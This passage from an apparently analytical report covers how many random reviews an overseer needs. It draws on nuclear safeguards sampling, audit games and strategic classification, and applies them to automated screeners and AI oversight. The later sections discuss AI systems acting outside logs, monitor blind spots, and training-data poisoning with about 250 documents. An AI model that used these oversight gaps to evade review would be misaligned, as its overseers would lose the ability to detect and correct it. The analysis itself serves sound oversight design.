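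The largest estimate concerns water pollution. US regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and inspect fewer than 10% of them each year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, predicted which facilities would fail an inspection and calculated that inspecting the high-risk ones could find over seven times as many violations as current practice. *Innovations in Environmental Compliance*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, says their method could double the number. The lower figure probably accounts for practical constraints, since Hino and colleagues also considered institutional limits and attempts to game the system. The EPA has since set up a National Targeting Center to supply regulators with predictive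 models, according to the University of Chicago's E&E Lab.

### Predicted gains and gains after subjects adapt

Hino and colleagues' estimate combines new inspection rates with past violation rates. Past data can show where inspectors would have found violations, but not how facilities would behave once they knew the new rule.

Suppose a regulator can inspect 100 of 1,000 plants. A model rates 200 plants as high-risk, and 60 of them are in violation, compared with 20 of the other 800. If the regulator picks plants at random, it finds eight violations on average. If it picks all 100 from the high-risk group, it can expect to find 30 based on past data, almost four times as many.

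Now suppose that 40 of the 60 high-risk violators respond, either by complying or by moving the violation to a part of the plant that inspectors do not examine. Inspectors find 10 violations instead of the predicted 30 in both cases, so they cannot tell from that number which response occurred, as with the screener's flags in the opening example. Targeting also leaves the other 800 plants without inspections. If the violation rate at those plants doubled, total violations would fall from 80 to 60 if the 40 violators had complied, but rise to 100 if they had moved their violations.

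The six main studies differ in how much of their evidence comes from observed behaviour.

| Study | Measured response to real inspections | Simulated or predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Zou | Pollution 1.6% higher on unmonitored days | None |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 35% fewer night accidents with rotating checkpoints | 97% less drunk driving if drivers know the strategy |
| Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak | Stalls selling hake down 19 points with unpredictable visits, 6 with predictable ones | Concentrating on one market works better if inspectors are too few |
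| Duflo and colleagues | Slightly better compliance after inspections doubled | Three times the pollution reduction from the regulator's own choices |
| Johnson and colleagues | 9% fewer serious injuries after an inspection | Up to twice as many injuries prevented |
| Hino and colleagues | None | Over seven times as many violations found |

Only Hino and colleagues rely entirely on prediction. Johnson and colleagues measured the effect of inspections on inspected workplaces, but their estimate for better targeting assumes that employers would not respond to the targeting rule, which they could do by reporting fewer injuries. According to an analysis from the Center for Progressive Reform, targeting by injury rate alone already misses firms whose rates are low because their reports are inaccurate. A rule that uses satellite readings of emissions, as the E&E Lab's newer models do, is probably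 harder to game, because a plant would usually have to pollute less to change its score.

The evidence for targeting and the evidence against predictability are compatible. Targeting finds more violations per inspection as long as subjects behave as they did before. Predictability does the most harm where subjects can easily change the time, place or method of a violation, as vendors with several markets and drivers with several roads could. Where changing is expensive, as for a coal plant, a regulator can target heavily and lose little. No study in the table tested a machine-learned targeting rule on subjects who had time to adapt to it, so the size of the lasting gain is unknown.

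### From inspectors to an automated screener

A screener examines every case, so a subject gains nothing by waiting for an unmonitored day. Similarly, Zou found no pollution gap around air monitors that ran daily. The subject's remaining option is to disguise the violation, as the vendors did with frozen fish. There is less field evidence on disguise than on timing, because no experiment varied how well inspectors could recognise a disguised violation.

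Those being screened may also adapt at very different speeds. Vendors learned from a handful of visits over a month. A firm that submits thousands of cases a day could learn what a screener escalates within hours, while a person who files one tax return a year might never learn it. An AI system that keeps no memory between tasks would adapt mainly through further training. The percentages from Rajasthan and Chile therefore can't be used to predict how quickly, or by how much, a particular screener will lose accuracy.

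Checkpoints are also more visible than file reviews. The average checkpoint in Rajasthan caught fewer than two drunk drivers, but many people learned of the checks because police stopped about 106 vehicles and hundreds more drove past. When a reviewer opens an unflagged file, usually nobody outside the organisation knows. Unannounced random review will therefore probably deter less than a checkpoint at the same inspection rate.

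## Finding how many random reviews a detection guarantee needs

Only random review can catch a subject who has found a route that the screener never flags, so the overseer has to decide how many random reviews are enough. Nuclear inspectors have a standard way to answer the same question. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but its inspectors cannot measure every container and fuel assembly in a plant. They start from the amount of material whose loss they want to detect and calculate how many items to measure.

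### From a goal to a sample size

That amount is normally one significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable processing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors sort a plant's items into strata, groups of items that are physically and chemically alike, and compare a sample from each stratum with the operator's records. A defect is an item whose measured content differs from the declared amount by more than measurement error can explain. The non-detection probability, β, is the chance that inspectors find no defect when the goal quantity is missing. The agency commonly aims for a detection probability (1 − β) of 20%, 50% or 90%.

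Suppose a stratum has N items with x kg in each, and the goal quantity is M. To steal M, a thief who empties items completely has to empty at least d items, where d is M/x rounded up. Inspectors need a sample size n that keeps the chance of missing all of these d defective items no higher than β. Assume for now that measuring a defective item always reveals the defect.

Inspectors draw the n items at random and never draw the same item twice. The first defect escapes the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, the n sampled items all lie among the other N − 1, so the second defect escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing through all d defects gives

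P(miss all) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1).

The probability that a random sample contains no defect is the number of possible samples without a defect divided by the total number of possible samples. Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability.

The exact expression has no simple solution for n, but the first factor is the largest, so the product is at most (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that upper limit equal to β and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

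n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up.

Because the formula slightly overstates the chance of a miss, it asks for a few more measurements than necessary.

In a technical manual for inspectors, IAEA (1982) applies the formula to 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each, with the goal of a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 1,500 kg. A thief would have to empty 75 items to take that much, and the formula gives 470 measurements, about 4% of the items. For 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium each and a goal of detecting a loss of 8 kg, it gives 48 measurements, or 13% of the containers. The share is larger because a thief would have to empty only 22 containers.

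### Why the hiding place does not matter

The formula depends on the number of defects but not their location, because every set of n items is equally likely to be the sample. No hiding place is therefore better than another, even for a violator who knows N, n and the whole method, provided the draw stays unknown until the defects are in place. Automated screening cannot provide this guarantee, because its recall differs from route to route.

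Giving each item the same chance of selection is not enough to guarantee detection at a given rate. Suppose inspectors measure every fifth item from a random starting point, so each item has a 20% chance of selection. A violator who knows the interval can place ten defects five items apart. The sample then contains all of them or none, so the detection probability is 20%. A fully random sample of the same size would have about an 89% chance of including at least one defect.

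The guarantee also holds when a thief spreads the theft over several strata. In stratum k, the formula leaves a share β^(x_k/M) of the items unmeasured, where x_k is the amount in each item. Taking M_k from that stratum means emptying M_k/x_k items, and all of them go unmeasured with probability β^(M_k/M). Multiplying these probabilities over all strata gives β again, because the amounts M_k add up to M. The IAEA manual includes an example of a fuel plant with seven strata and a β of 5%, where a theft of 1,500 kg divided in three ways would go undetected with probabilities of 4.4%, 4.9% and 4.3%. These are below 5% mainly because inspectors round each sample up.

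In that plant, inspectors measure about 4% of the items that hold 20 kg but only 1% of those that hold 5 kg. The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the inspector chooses sample sizes to minimise the thief's best chance of escape. This gives almost the same sample sizes (479 measurements instead of 470 in the first stratum). An overseer who can estimate the harm from one violation in each stratum of unflagged cases could likewise set each stratum's random review rate roughly in proportion to that harm.

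### A few large falsifications or many small ones

A thief need not empty the items. The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of defect:

- **Gross defect:** all or most of the declared material is missing.
- **Partial defect:** some of the material is missing, but a fraction remains.
- **Bias defect:** only a small fraction is missing.

The formula gives only the selection probability, which is the chance that the sample includes a defective item. Detection also depends on the identification probability, which is the chance that the measurement then reveals the defect. Smaller defects are harder to recognise, but the thief needs more of them.

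Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, show how the two interact. Their example is a pond with 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium. A significant quantity is the plutonium in 384 pins, which could come from four whole assemblies or from one pin in each of 384 assemblies. Inspectors have three instruments. A simple viewer takes three seconds per assembly but recognises only an empty one. A digital camera takes about a minute and detects the loss of at least 30% of the pins. A gamma-ray scanner can detect a single missing pin but takes seven minutes per measurement.

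The table shows how a plan with 25 scanner, 65 camera and 10 viewer measurements performs against different thefts of 8 kg.

| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies affected | Measurements able to identify the defect | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 25 | 98% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 95 | 5 | 90 | 17% |
| 96 | 4 | 100 | 15% |

The plan is least likely to detect a thief who takes 28 pins from each affected assembly, just below the camera's threshold. Thefts of the fewest pins per assembly are the easiest to detect, because they affect so many assemblies that even 25 scans will probably include one. If the thief takes the same number of pins from each affected assembly, raising the detection probability to 90% for every possible number requires 379 scanner, 543 camera and 172 viewer measurements. These would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which Krieger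 and colleagues call unrealistic.

Another of their examples resembles automated screening more closely. Inspectors use the viewer on 1,980 assemblies and the scanner on the other 20, so they check every assembly in the pond. The detection probability is still only about 3%, because the viewer cannot detect a theft that leaves a single pin in each assembly. Similarly, a screener that examines every case is little help against violations it cannot recognise.

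IAEA experts therefore calculate the detection probability for a range of thefts, from a few gross defects to many bias defects, and report the lowest value rather than an average (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021, *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model*). A screening scheme could similarly report the detection probability on its weakest known route beside its average recall.

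### Tests of the formula's assumptions

The approximation is very accurate. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that it exceeds the exact sample size by at most three measurements in any case relevant to safeguards. The calculation needs more care when the goal is to detect a given defect rate, because the rate may not correspond to a whole number of defects. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, gives the example of 78 items with a defect rate of 3%, or 2.34 defects. Putting 2.34 into the exact expression gives a sample of 56. Treating it as a 66% chance of two defects and a 34% chance of three gives the correct answer, 58.

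Variation in item size can matter much more, because the formula assumes that every item in a stratum holds the average amount. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, drop this assumption and model a thief who empties as few items as possible. Suppose an overseer wants a 95% chance of detecting $1 million of fraud among 9,850 unflagged claims averaging $25,000. At that average, the fraud would take 40 false claims, so the overseer reviews 711 claims. If the violators choose claims worth $100,000 each, they need only ten, and the detection probability falls to 53%. Putting large claims in their own stratum and sampling it at a higher rate would correct most of this shortfall.

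The IAEA also assumes that a thief takes the same amount from every affected item. Krieger and colleagues tested this on a pond of 2,000 assemblies, with a sampling plan designed for 50% detection. A thief who took 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of 10 would be caught with 91% probability. Their paper also reported that using the instruments in a different order reduced this to 85%. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021) simulated the inspection in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*. They got 91% in both orders, traced the discrepancy to an error in the original formula, and then proved that the order never matters. When they replaced the instruments' sharp thresholds with normally distributed measurement errors, the detection probability was 92%.

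The uneven theft in that example was a poor choice for the thief because it affected 31 assemblies and removed enough pins from ten of them for the camera to detect. The example does not prove that equal removal is always the worst case for inspectors. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) tested the same assumption with a wider set of simulations and found "significant complexity" in the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements.

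Krieger and colleagues found a shortfall in detection probability for a pond with two classes of assembly, one containing 1.5 kg of plutonium per assembly and the other 3 kg. Their plan gave a 90% chance of detecting a theft of 8 kg from either class alone. If the thief took 2 kg from the first class and 6 kg from the second, the probability fell to 88.1%. Rounding explains part of the gap, because taking 8 kg from the second class means emptying at least three assemblies, while taking 6 kg means emptying only two. Seven more measurements in each class restored the 90% for every split in whole kilograms, although a split of 4.5 and 3.5 kg still gave 89.8%.

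These errors are small compared with the effect of a theft that most of the instruments cannot identify. An overseer who uses the formula should therefore worry less about its mathematics than about how many violations it assumes and how well reviewers can recognise them.

### Sample sizes for the running example

In the organisation from the opening example, the stratum is the week's 9,850 unflagged cases and the defects are the violations among them. The screener missed 10 violations that week, and could miss 40 or more if subjects learned to avoid it. The table gives the number of random reviews the formula requires for different detection probabilities, and the detection probability that the current 50 reviews provide. It assumes that reviewers make no errors.

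| Hidden violations (d) | Reviews for 20% | Reviews for 50% | Reviews for 95% | Detection probability with 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 170 | 711 | 18% |
| 10 | 218 | 660 | 2,550 | 5% |
| 1 | 1,970 | 4,925 | 9,358 | 0.5% |

The exact calculation lowers the first two figures in the 95% column by one each, to 710 and 2,549. Both far exceed the 200 cases the staff can review in a week, even if they stopped reading flagged cases.

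The overseer should set d to the smallest number of hidden violations it must be able to detect, rather than the number it expects, because subjects can change how many they commit. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, raised a similar objection to an IAEA planning figure for how much a thief would vary the falsifications from item to item. Because the thief controls that variation, Sanborn described how to calculate samples large enough to detect the thief's strategy.

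A 95% guarantee means only a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. On average, 711 random reviews would find about three of the 40 hidden violations, and the other 37 would go undetected unless the first catches led to a wider search. The IAEA manual treats that follow-up as a separate decision, with options that include checking the whole stratum and estimating the number of defects. Estimating how many violations the screener misses requires other methods.

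Reviewer errors increase the number of reviews needed. If reviewers recognise 90% of violations, the required sample rises from 711 reviews to 790. At the 13.6% accuracy of Anthropic's paid testers, reading all 9,850 cases once would give only a 77% chance of recognising at least one of ten violations.

Overseers can make a guarantee seem to need far fewer reviews by expressing the goal as a rate. The US Department of Energy requires 95% confidence that no more than 3%, 5% or 10% of items are defective, depending on the category of material. Wendelberger's tables show that as the population grows, the necessary sample levels off at 99, 59 and 29 items respectively, even for a population of ten million. For 9,850 cases and a limit of 3%, 98 reviews are enough, which the organisation could complete in two weeks of random review. But 3% of 9,850 is about 296 violations, almost 30 times as many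 as the screener missed. An organisation that reports "95% confidence" should therefore also state how many violations its limit allows.

### Adding up the weeks

With fifty random reviews a week, the chance of having found at least one violation grows over time. If subjects hide 40 new violations among the unflagged cases every week, that chance reaches 95% after 15 weeks. If they hide ten a week, it takes 59 weeks. In either case, subjects would have committed about 600 violations by then, and reviewers would have found about three on average.

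Accumulated samples can therefore reveal a persistent problem, though slowly, but they are much less useful for detecting a brief one. If ten violations occur in one week and none afterwards, reviews of later cases cannot find them. The overseer could instead review 50 more of that week's files each week, but reaching a 95% chance of detection would take 51 weeks, and nobody would be sampling newer cases in the meantime.

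Waiting also does not change the chance of detecting a single violation, which remains 0.51%. A subject who hides one violation every week for a year has a 23% chance of being caught at least once, but this improves deterrence only if the overseer then reopens the subject's earlier cases and penalises those violations too. Otherwise the required penalty remains 196 times the gain.

### Where the comparison with safeguards breaks down

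The IAEA's formula works because a state needs a minimum amount of plutonium to make a weapon, but few other violators face such a minimum. A single fraudulent payment can be worthwhile to a fraudster, and a single dangerous command from a coding agent can do all the harm the overseer fears. In such cases d is 1, and a high detection probability requires reviewing most of the stream.

A state that diverts nuclear material also needs every one of its defects to stay hidden, since finding one exposes the scheme. But if ten people each file one false tax return, each faces only their own small risk, and catching one does not stop the other nine. The 5% chance of finding at least one of them is useful to the overseer as a warning but deters none of them. The comparison with safeguards works better for a single subject with many cases, such as a firm that submits thousands of claims or an AI system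 that carries out thousands of tasks. A confirmed violation then gives the overseer a reason to examine the subject's other cases.

Inspectors also begin with an operator's list of everything in the stratum, so they know N, and they can find and measure any item they draw. But many violations never enter a case stream, such as unreported income or an action an AI system takes outside the logs. Random review of the recorded cases cannot find these violations at any sample size. In some streams the subjects also control N. If they double their submissions and the staff still review 50 cases, the chance of finding at least one of ten hidden violations falls from 5% to 2.5%. Randomly reviewing a fixed share of cases would preserve the detection probability but double the number of reviews.

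Finally, inspectors can test an instrument on material whose content they know and include its limits in the calculation, as Krieger and colleagues did with the 30% threshold. A reviewer's accuracy is harder to measure because it can vary with the type of violation and the length of the queue. Where a rule is vague, reviewers may disagree about what counts as a violation. An overseer that has not measured its reviewers' accuracy can state how likely a violation is to reach a reviewer, but not how likely the scheme is to detect it.

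## Dividing reviews among flagged and unflagged cases

Every random review takes time that a reviewer could spend on a flagged case. The organisation in the running example can do 200 reviews a week. So far it has reviewed all 150 flagged cases and 50 of the 9,850 unflagged ones. It could instead review 100 of each, or ignore the flags and review 2% of all cases at random.

| Flagged cases reviewed | Unflagged cases reviewed | Weekly catches if nobody adapts | Weekly catches if all 50 violations avoid a flag | Smallest L/g that deters on the unflagged route |
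|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 40 | 0.25 | 196 |
| 100 | 100 | 27 | 0.5 | 97.5 |
| 3 | 197 | 1 | 1 | 49 |

If nobody adapts, moving 50 reviews from flagged to unflagged cases (from a 150/50 split to 100/100) reduces catches by about 13 a week, or fewer if staff skip the flags with the lowest scores. It also doubles ρ, which halves the smallest penalty that deters a subject who has found an unflagged route. If all 50 violations move to that route, both splits catch fewer than one a week. The screener would then flag only 110 cases, all lawful, so the 150/50 split would have 40 spare reviews, and using them for random review would raise its catches to about 0.46 a week. Random review at these rates is a poor way to catch violations, but it is worth doing for deterrence and for what it reveals about the screener's misses.

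The extra deterrence is easy to overestimate, because a subject who weighs gain against loss changes behaviour only when the rate crosses a threshold. Doubling ρ deters subjects on the unflagged route only if the penalty is between 97.5 and 196 times the gain. With a lower penalty they violate even at the doubled rate, and with a higher one they already comply at the original rate. If the penalty is four times the gain, as in the Leipzig experiment, doubling ρ affects only subjects who would lose between 95% and 97.5% of their gain by changing route.

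With the same penalty, deterrence does not require reviewing every flagged case. A 20% review rate, or 30 flagged cases a week, would deter anyone who expects a flag. But using the other 170 reviews on unflagged cases would raise ρ only to 1.7%, and subjects who could avoid a flag would still violate. The organisation would give up 32 catches a week and deter almost nobody new. It would do better to concentrate its random reviews in one stratum of unflagged cases, such as the largest claims. Fifty reviews are enough for a 20% rate in a stratum of 250 cases, although this helps only if subjects cannot easily move their violations to another stratum.

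### A separate rate for each kind of claim

Das and colleagues work out how to set different rates for different claims. In their model, each applicant for a benefit belongs to one category but can claim to belong to another. A claim for category k brings a payment of pay(k). The agency audits such claims with probability p_k, and an applicant whose claim turns out to be false pays a penalty of pen(k). A false claim for category k is therefore worth pay(k) − p_k × pen(k) on average. Setting this equal to some value u and solving for the audit rate gives

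ρ_k(u) = (pay(k) − u)/pen(k).

This is the review rate at which a false claim for category k is worth exactly u. It applies only to that kind of claim, unlike ρ, which is the review rate for all unflagged cases. If an agency uses the same u for every category, all the false claims an applicant might make are worth the same.

One of the paper's simulations has payments of 1, 2 and 3 for the bottom, middle and top categories, with penalties of 3.5 and 4.5 for falsely claiming the middle and top. An applicant in the bottom category gets 1 by telling the truth. To make a false middle or top claim also worth 1 on average, the agency has to audit 28.6% of middle claims and 44.4% of top claims. If it audited both at 28.6%, a false top claim would be worth 1.71, and everyone in the bottom category would make one. If it audited both at 44.4%, the extra audits of middle claims would deter nobody. Bottom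 claims need no audits, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

For any set of audit rates, let û be the value of the most profitable lie. Applicants whose honest payment is above û do best by telling the truth, and those whose honest payment is below û do best by telling a lie worth û. Auditing other claims more often changes nobody's behaviour, because applicants who lie choose only the most profitable lies. In a screening scheme, adding reviews on a route that subjects already avoid therefore has no deterrent effect.

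The smallest case has two categories, low and high, with payments of 1 and 2 and a penalty of 4 for a false high claim. If the agency audits high claims with probability p, a low applicant who lies gets 2 − 4p on average, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Every low applicant therefore lies when p is below 25%, and none do when it is above 25%. This agrees with the deterrence condition, since a lie gains the applicant 1 if it succeeds and loses 3 if the agency audits it.

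At exactly 25%, low applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the model does not determine which they will do. Das and colleagues assume that when several equilibria are possible, applicants settle on the one that is worst for the agency. In their example, half of the applicants are in each category, and the agency's payoff is 0.25 if the low ones lie when the review rate is 25%. Just above 25%, the payoff jumps to almost 1.875. No rate is optimal, because from any rate above 25% the agency can do slightly better by moving closer to 25%. In practice, an overseer should leave a margin above 25%, since setting the rate slightly too low reduces the payoff far more than setting it slightly too high.

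### Reviews held in reserve

If an agency can do only a fixed number of audits, its audit rate falls as more people claim the high payment. Suppose 1,000 people apply in the two-category example and 500 of them are in the high category. If everyone is honest, 126 audits cover just over 25% of the 500 high claims. But if all 1,000 claim the high payment, the same 126 audits cover only 12.6% of the claims, which makes lying profitable.

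Both situations are equilibria. An agency with 126 audits could see years of honest claims followed by a wave of false ones, with no change in its budget or penalties. Das and colleagues show that the agency can rule out such a wave only if it can audit more than 25% of claims even when everyone makes the high claim, which takes more than 250 audits. As long as applicants are honest, about half of that capacity goes unused. Below this threshold, universal lying is an equilibrium whatever the agency does, and the agency should put all its audits on the highest claims.

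The organisation in the running example needs a similar reserve if it promises to review a fixed percentage of unflagged cases, because it will need extra reviewers in busy weeks. A manager who sees the reserve reviewers idle may want to cut them, although their availability helps keep subjects honest.

The agency can use its reserve by announcing a rule that depends on the claims it receives, such as moving all its audits to high claims when it receives more of them than expected. This requires knowing roughly how many applicants really belong in each category. If the agency pays for each audit and has no fixed limit on audits, such a rule does no better than well-chosen fixed rates, as long as no single applicant can noticeably change the totals and penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. Das and colleagues give two real examples of such penalties: Virginia's charge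 for evading a road toll, which is the toll plus a fee of up to $100, and Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If penalties rise faster than payments, their proof no longer applies, and adapting the rates might help.

Applicants respond only to the review rates they end up facing, so any outcome an adaptive rule can produce is also an equilibrium under some set of fixed rates. Fixed rates are simpler to explain and check, so an overseer without a hard limit on reviews has little reason to use anything more complicated.

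Complete honesty may also not be worth the audits it requires. In another of the paper's simulations, when most applicants belong to the top category, the agency does best to let everyone claim it, because exposing the few liars would mean auditing many honest people. The running example has 199 lawful cases for each violation, so it is also worth checking whether deterring the last few violations justifies the reviews required.

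### Subjects with several routes

A subject who can break a rule in several ways will compare them, and the comparison includes the option of meeting the requirement honestly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a firm that scores applicants on several features and decides how often to verify each one. Let p_j be the probability that the firm detects a faked feature j. Let Δ be the difference for the applicant between being accepted and being caught, and D_j the amount the applicant saves by faking feature j instead of taking the best honest option. The firm deters this fake when

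p_jΔ ≥ D_j.

This is the deterrence condition for a subject with a switching cost, p ≥ (g − k)/(g + L), with Δ in place of g + L and D_j in place of g − k. It must now hold for every route that would otherwise be profitable.

In the paper's running example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. Applicants can raise their income or fake it, earn the credential but not fake it, and overstate their assets but not increase them. The payoff is 1 for being accepted and −1 for being caught, so Δ is 2. The table gives the total cost of each way of reaching the required score, including the risk of detection.

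| Way of reaching the score | No checks | 5% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At 5% detection the applicant fakes the asset figure, and at 40% the applicant earns the credential instead. Lower rates are also enough to deter faking. Faking income saves 0.3 compared with earning the credential, so deterring it takes 15% detection. Faking assets saves 0.4, so deterring it takes 20%. The lender needs both rates, because if it checked assets at 20% but left income at 5%, the applicant would fake income.

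Applicants who cannot afford to obtain the credential honestly respond to the checks by not applying. For a lender, this still prevents a bad loan, but an agency that wants violators to start complying would also have to make compliance affordable.

Verification also affects which features a screener can use. A designer might drop a feature that people can fake, even though it is informative about honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the designer can keep the feature if reviewers check it often enough. The gain is largest when the feature is informative, easy to fake and limited in range, so that the designer cannot separate applicants by demanding a higher score. In their extreme case, without verification, no fixed cut-off on the feature does better than rejecting everyone. Accepting only a random share of high scorers can recover part of the feature's value, because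 people then gain less by faking. Perfect verification recovers all of it.

Dividing the checks is fairly simple when each subject has only one profitable route. The firm should use its next check on the route where deterring a group of fakers brings the most value for the cost, which may not be the route that allows the largest fake. It becomes much harder when subjects have several routes each and the firm has a fixed number of checks, because closing one of a subject's routes achieves nothing if another stays open.

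Suppose a firm can close only two routes. Three subjects can each use route A or one other route, which is C for the first, D for the second and E for the third. Three more can each use route B or one other route, which is F, G or H respectively. A and B are the most popular routes, but closing both deters nobody, because all six subjects still have an alternative. Closing A and C deters the one subject who has no other route.

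Finding the best combination under such a cap is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. With only a few routes, the firm can still find the exact answer by trying the possible combinations. The problem is also easy if the firm pays for each check and has no cap. These results apply to a firm that counts only the subjects it deters. If it also values catching the others, how hard the problem is remains mostly an open question.

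An overseer with a fixed staff can conduct only a limited number of reviews, and it may misallocate them if it ranks routes by how many violators use them. It is better to start by identifying which groups of subjects have few alternatives, because a small number of reviews can deter those groups.

Some faking remains even when the firm has chosen its rates well, because subjects differ in how much they have to lose. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants would fake their assets, each saving 0.4, and the firm applies a single checking rate to all 1,000 asset claims. Δ is 4 for 100 of the fakers, 2 for another 100 and 1 for the last 100. To deter each group, the firm needs rates of 10%, 20% and 40% respectively, or 100, 200 and 400 checks.

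Going from 20% to 40% takes 200 more checks to deter 100 people, twice as many per person as the earlier steps. If deterring one faker is worth 1.5 checks, the firm should stop at 20% and accept that a third of the fakers will continue. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove the general version for a continuous range of subjects and conclude that remaining violations do not mean the audit has failed. The people who continue are those with the least to lose, so a modest increase in reviews is unlikely to change their behaviour.

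### Patrols, hospitals and AI oversight

Security planners have worked on a similar problem for two decades. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to a randomized allocation of limited resources across a set of targets, and an attacker observes the probabilities and then picks one target. Each side's payoff depends on which target the attacker picks and whether the defender is protecting it. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that US agencies have used these games to schedule air marshals, Coast Guard patrols and police at Los Angeles International Airport, and cites estimates that the schedules saved the government over $100 million.

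*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) added punishment to this model. The defender is an organisation such as a hospital, whose employees may look at patient records without a good reason. The hospital chooses the probability of auditing each access and the size of the punishment, and it publishes its policy. Fear of harsh punishment lowers productivity even if nobody is punished. Outsiders such as journalists or the government eventually discover the violations that the audits miss, and these do the hospital more damage than the ones it catches.

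Suppose the hospital can audit one of two accesses a day. Looking at a celebrity's record is worth 3 to an employee, and looking at an ordinary patient's is worth 1. An employee who is caught loses this gain and incurs a penalty of x. If the hospital always audited access to the celebrity's record, the employee could safely look at the ordinary patient's. If x is 1, the hospital minimises the employee's best payoff by auditing the celebrity's record two-thirds of the time and the ordinary patient's one-third of the time, which makes either violation worth 1/3 on average. One audit a day can deter both violations only if x exceeds about 1.73, with audit rates of roughly 63% for the celebrity's record and 37% for the ordinary patient's.

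The same equalisation appears in the general solution. When the hospital chooses a positive level of punishment and leaves some doubt about what it will audit, every access it audits is as attractive to the employee as the one the employee chooses. It does not audit accesses that would be less attractive than that even without audits. The best level of punishment is harder to find because the hospital's payoff can have several peaks as the punishment level x rises, and a search that stops at the first may miss the highest. The algorithm in *Audit Games* finds a policy as close to the best as required.

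Real organisations have several reviewers, who are not interchangeable. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to reviewers who can each examine only certain cases, such as a manager who audits only direct subordinates. If only two reviewers can judge a group of ten accesses and each can examine one a day, the audit probabilities for the ten can add up to at most 2, an average of 20% each. Spare reviewers in another department do not raise this limit. An overseer that plans with a single total for review capacity, as in the table at the start of this section, may therefore overestimate the review rate it can reach in a specialised stratum.

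Grouping cases by type keeps such calculations manageable. A hospital could set one rate for celebrities and another for everyone else, and a tax agency could treat high earners and expatriates as separate groups. The model also allows a different punishment for each group.

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to oversee AI systems. An organisation could use them to decide which training data to audit, how to spread evaluators over fields such as coding, medicine and law, and which model to assign to which task. Kim and colleagues direct the method mainly at people and institutions, such as contractors who submit misleading feedback, and do not assume the AI system itself has motives.

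Their survey of attacks on training data shows that some are much harder to audit for than others. In the studies they cite, corrupting 1% to 5% of preference data (records of which AI answers people prefer) noticeably shifted a model's behaviour. If 1% is corrupted, a random sample of about 300 items has a 95% chance of including at least one corrupted item. Attacks on the much larger text collections used in initial training needed only about 250 corrupted documents, whatever the collection's size. By the sample-size formula from nuclear safeguards, a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them requires sampling 1.2% of the collection, or about 119,000 of every ten million documents. Both figures assume that a reviewer would recognise a corrupted item, but some of these attacks use data that looks harmless.

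The proposal includes no experiment, and it needs numbers that nobody has yet measured well, including the harm from each kind of failure and the attacker's gain from it. An airport has a known list of terminals to protect, whereas the ways an AI system can fail are open-ended and change with each new model. Until someone measures these payoffs, the proposal is more useful as an argument for random audits than as a way to calculate exact audit rates.

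### More detection or heavier penalties

Subjects in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model respond only to the product p_jΔ, so an overseer can halve its reviews and keep the same deterrence by doubling Δ. Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment is the usual source for the idea that severe penalties can replace costly detection. In Das and colleagues' model, a heavier penalty never hurts the agency or society, because the agency can lower its audit rate in proportion and save money. This result holds only if audits never accuse an honest person.

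Reviewers make mistakes, but more random review can reduce the resulting harm to innocent subjects if the overseer uses it to lower the penalty. Suppose reviewers in the running example wrongly confirm a violation in 2% of the lawful cases they see, a violation earns the subject $1,000, and the organisation sets the penalty just high enough to deter subjects on the unflagged route. With the original mix of cases, the 150/50 split sends about 160 lawful cases to reviewers each week. They wrongly punish about 3.2 subjects at $196,000 each, or roughly $630,000 in total. Under the 100/100 split, they wrongly punish slightly more people, about 3.5 a week, but the penalty is $97,500 and the total falls to about $340,000.

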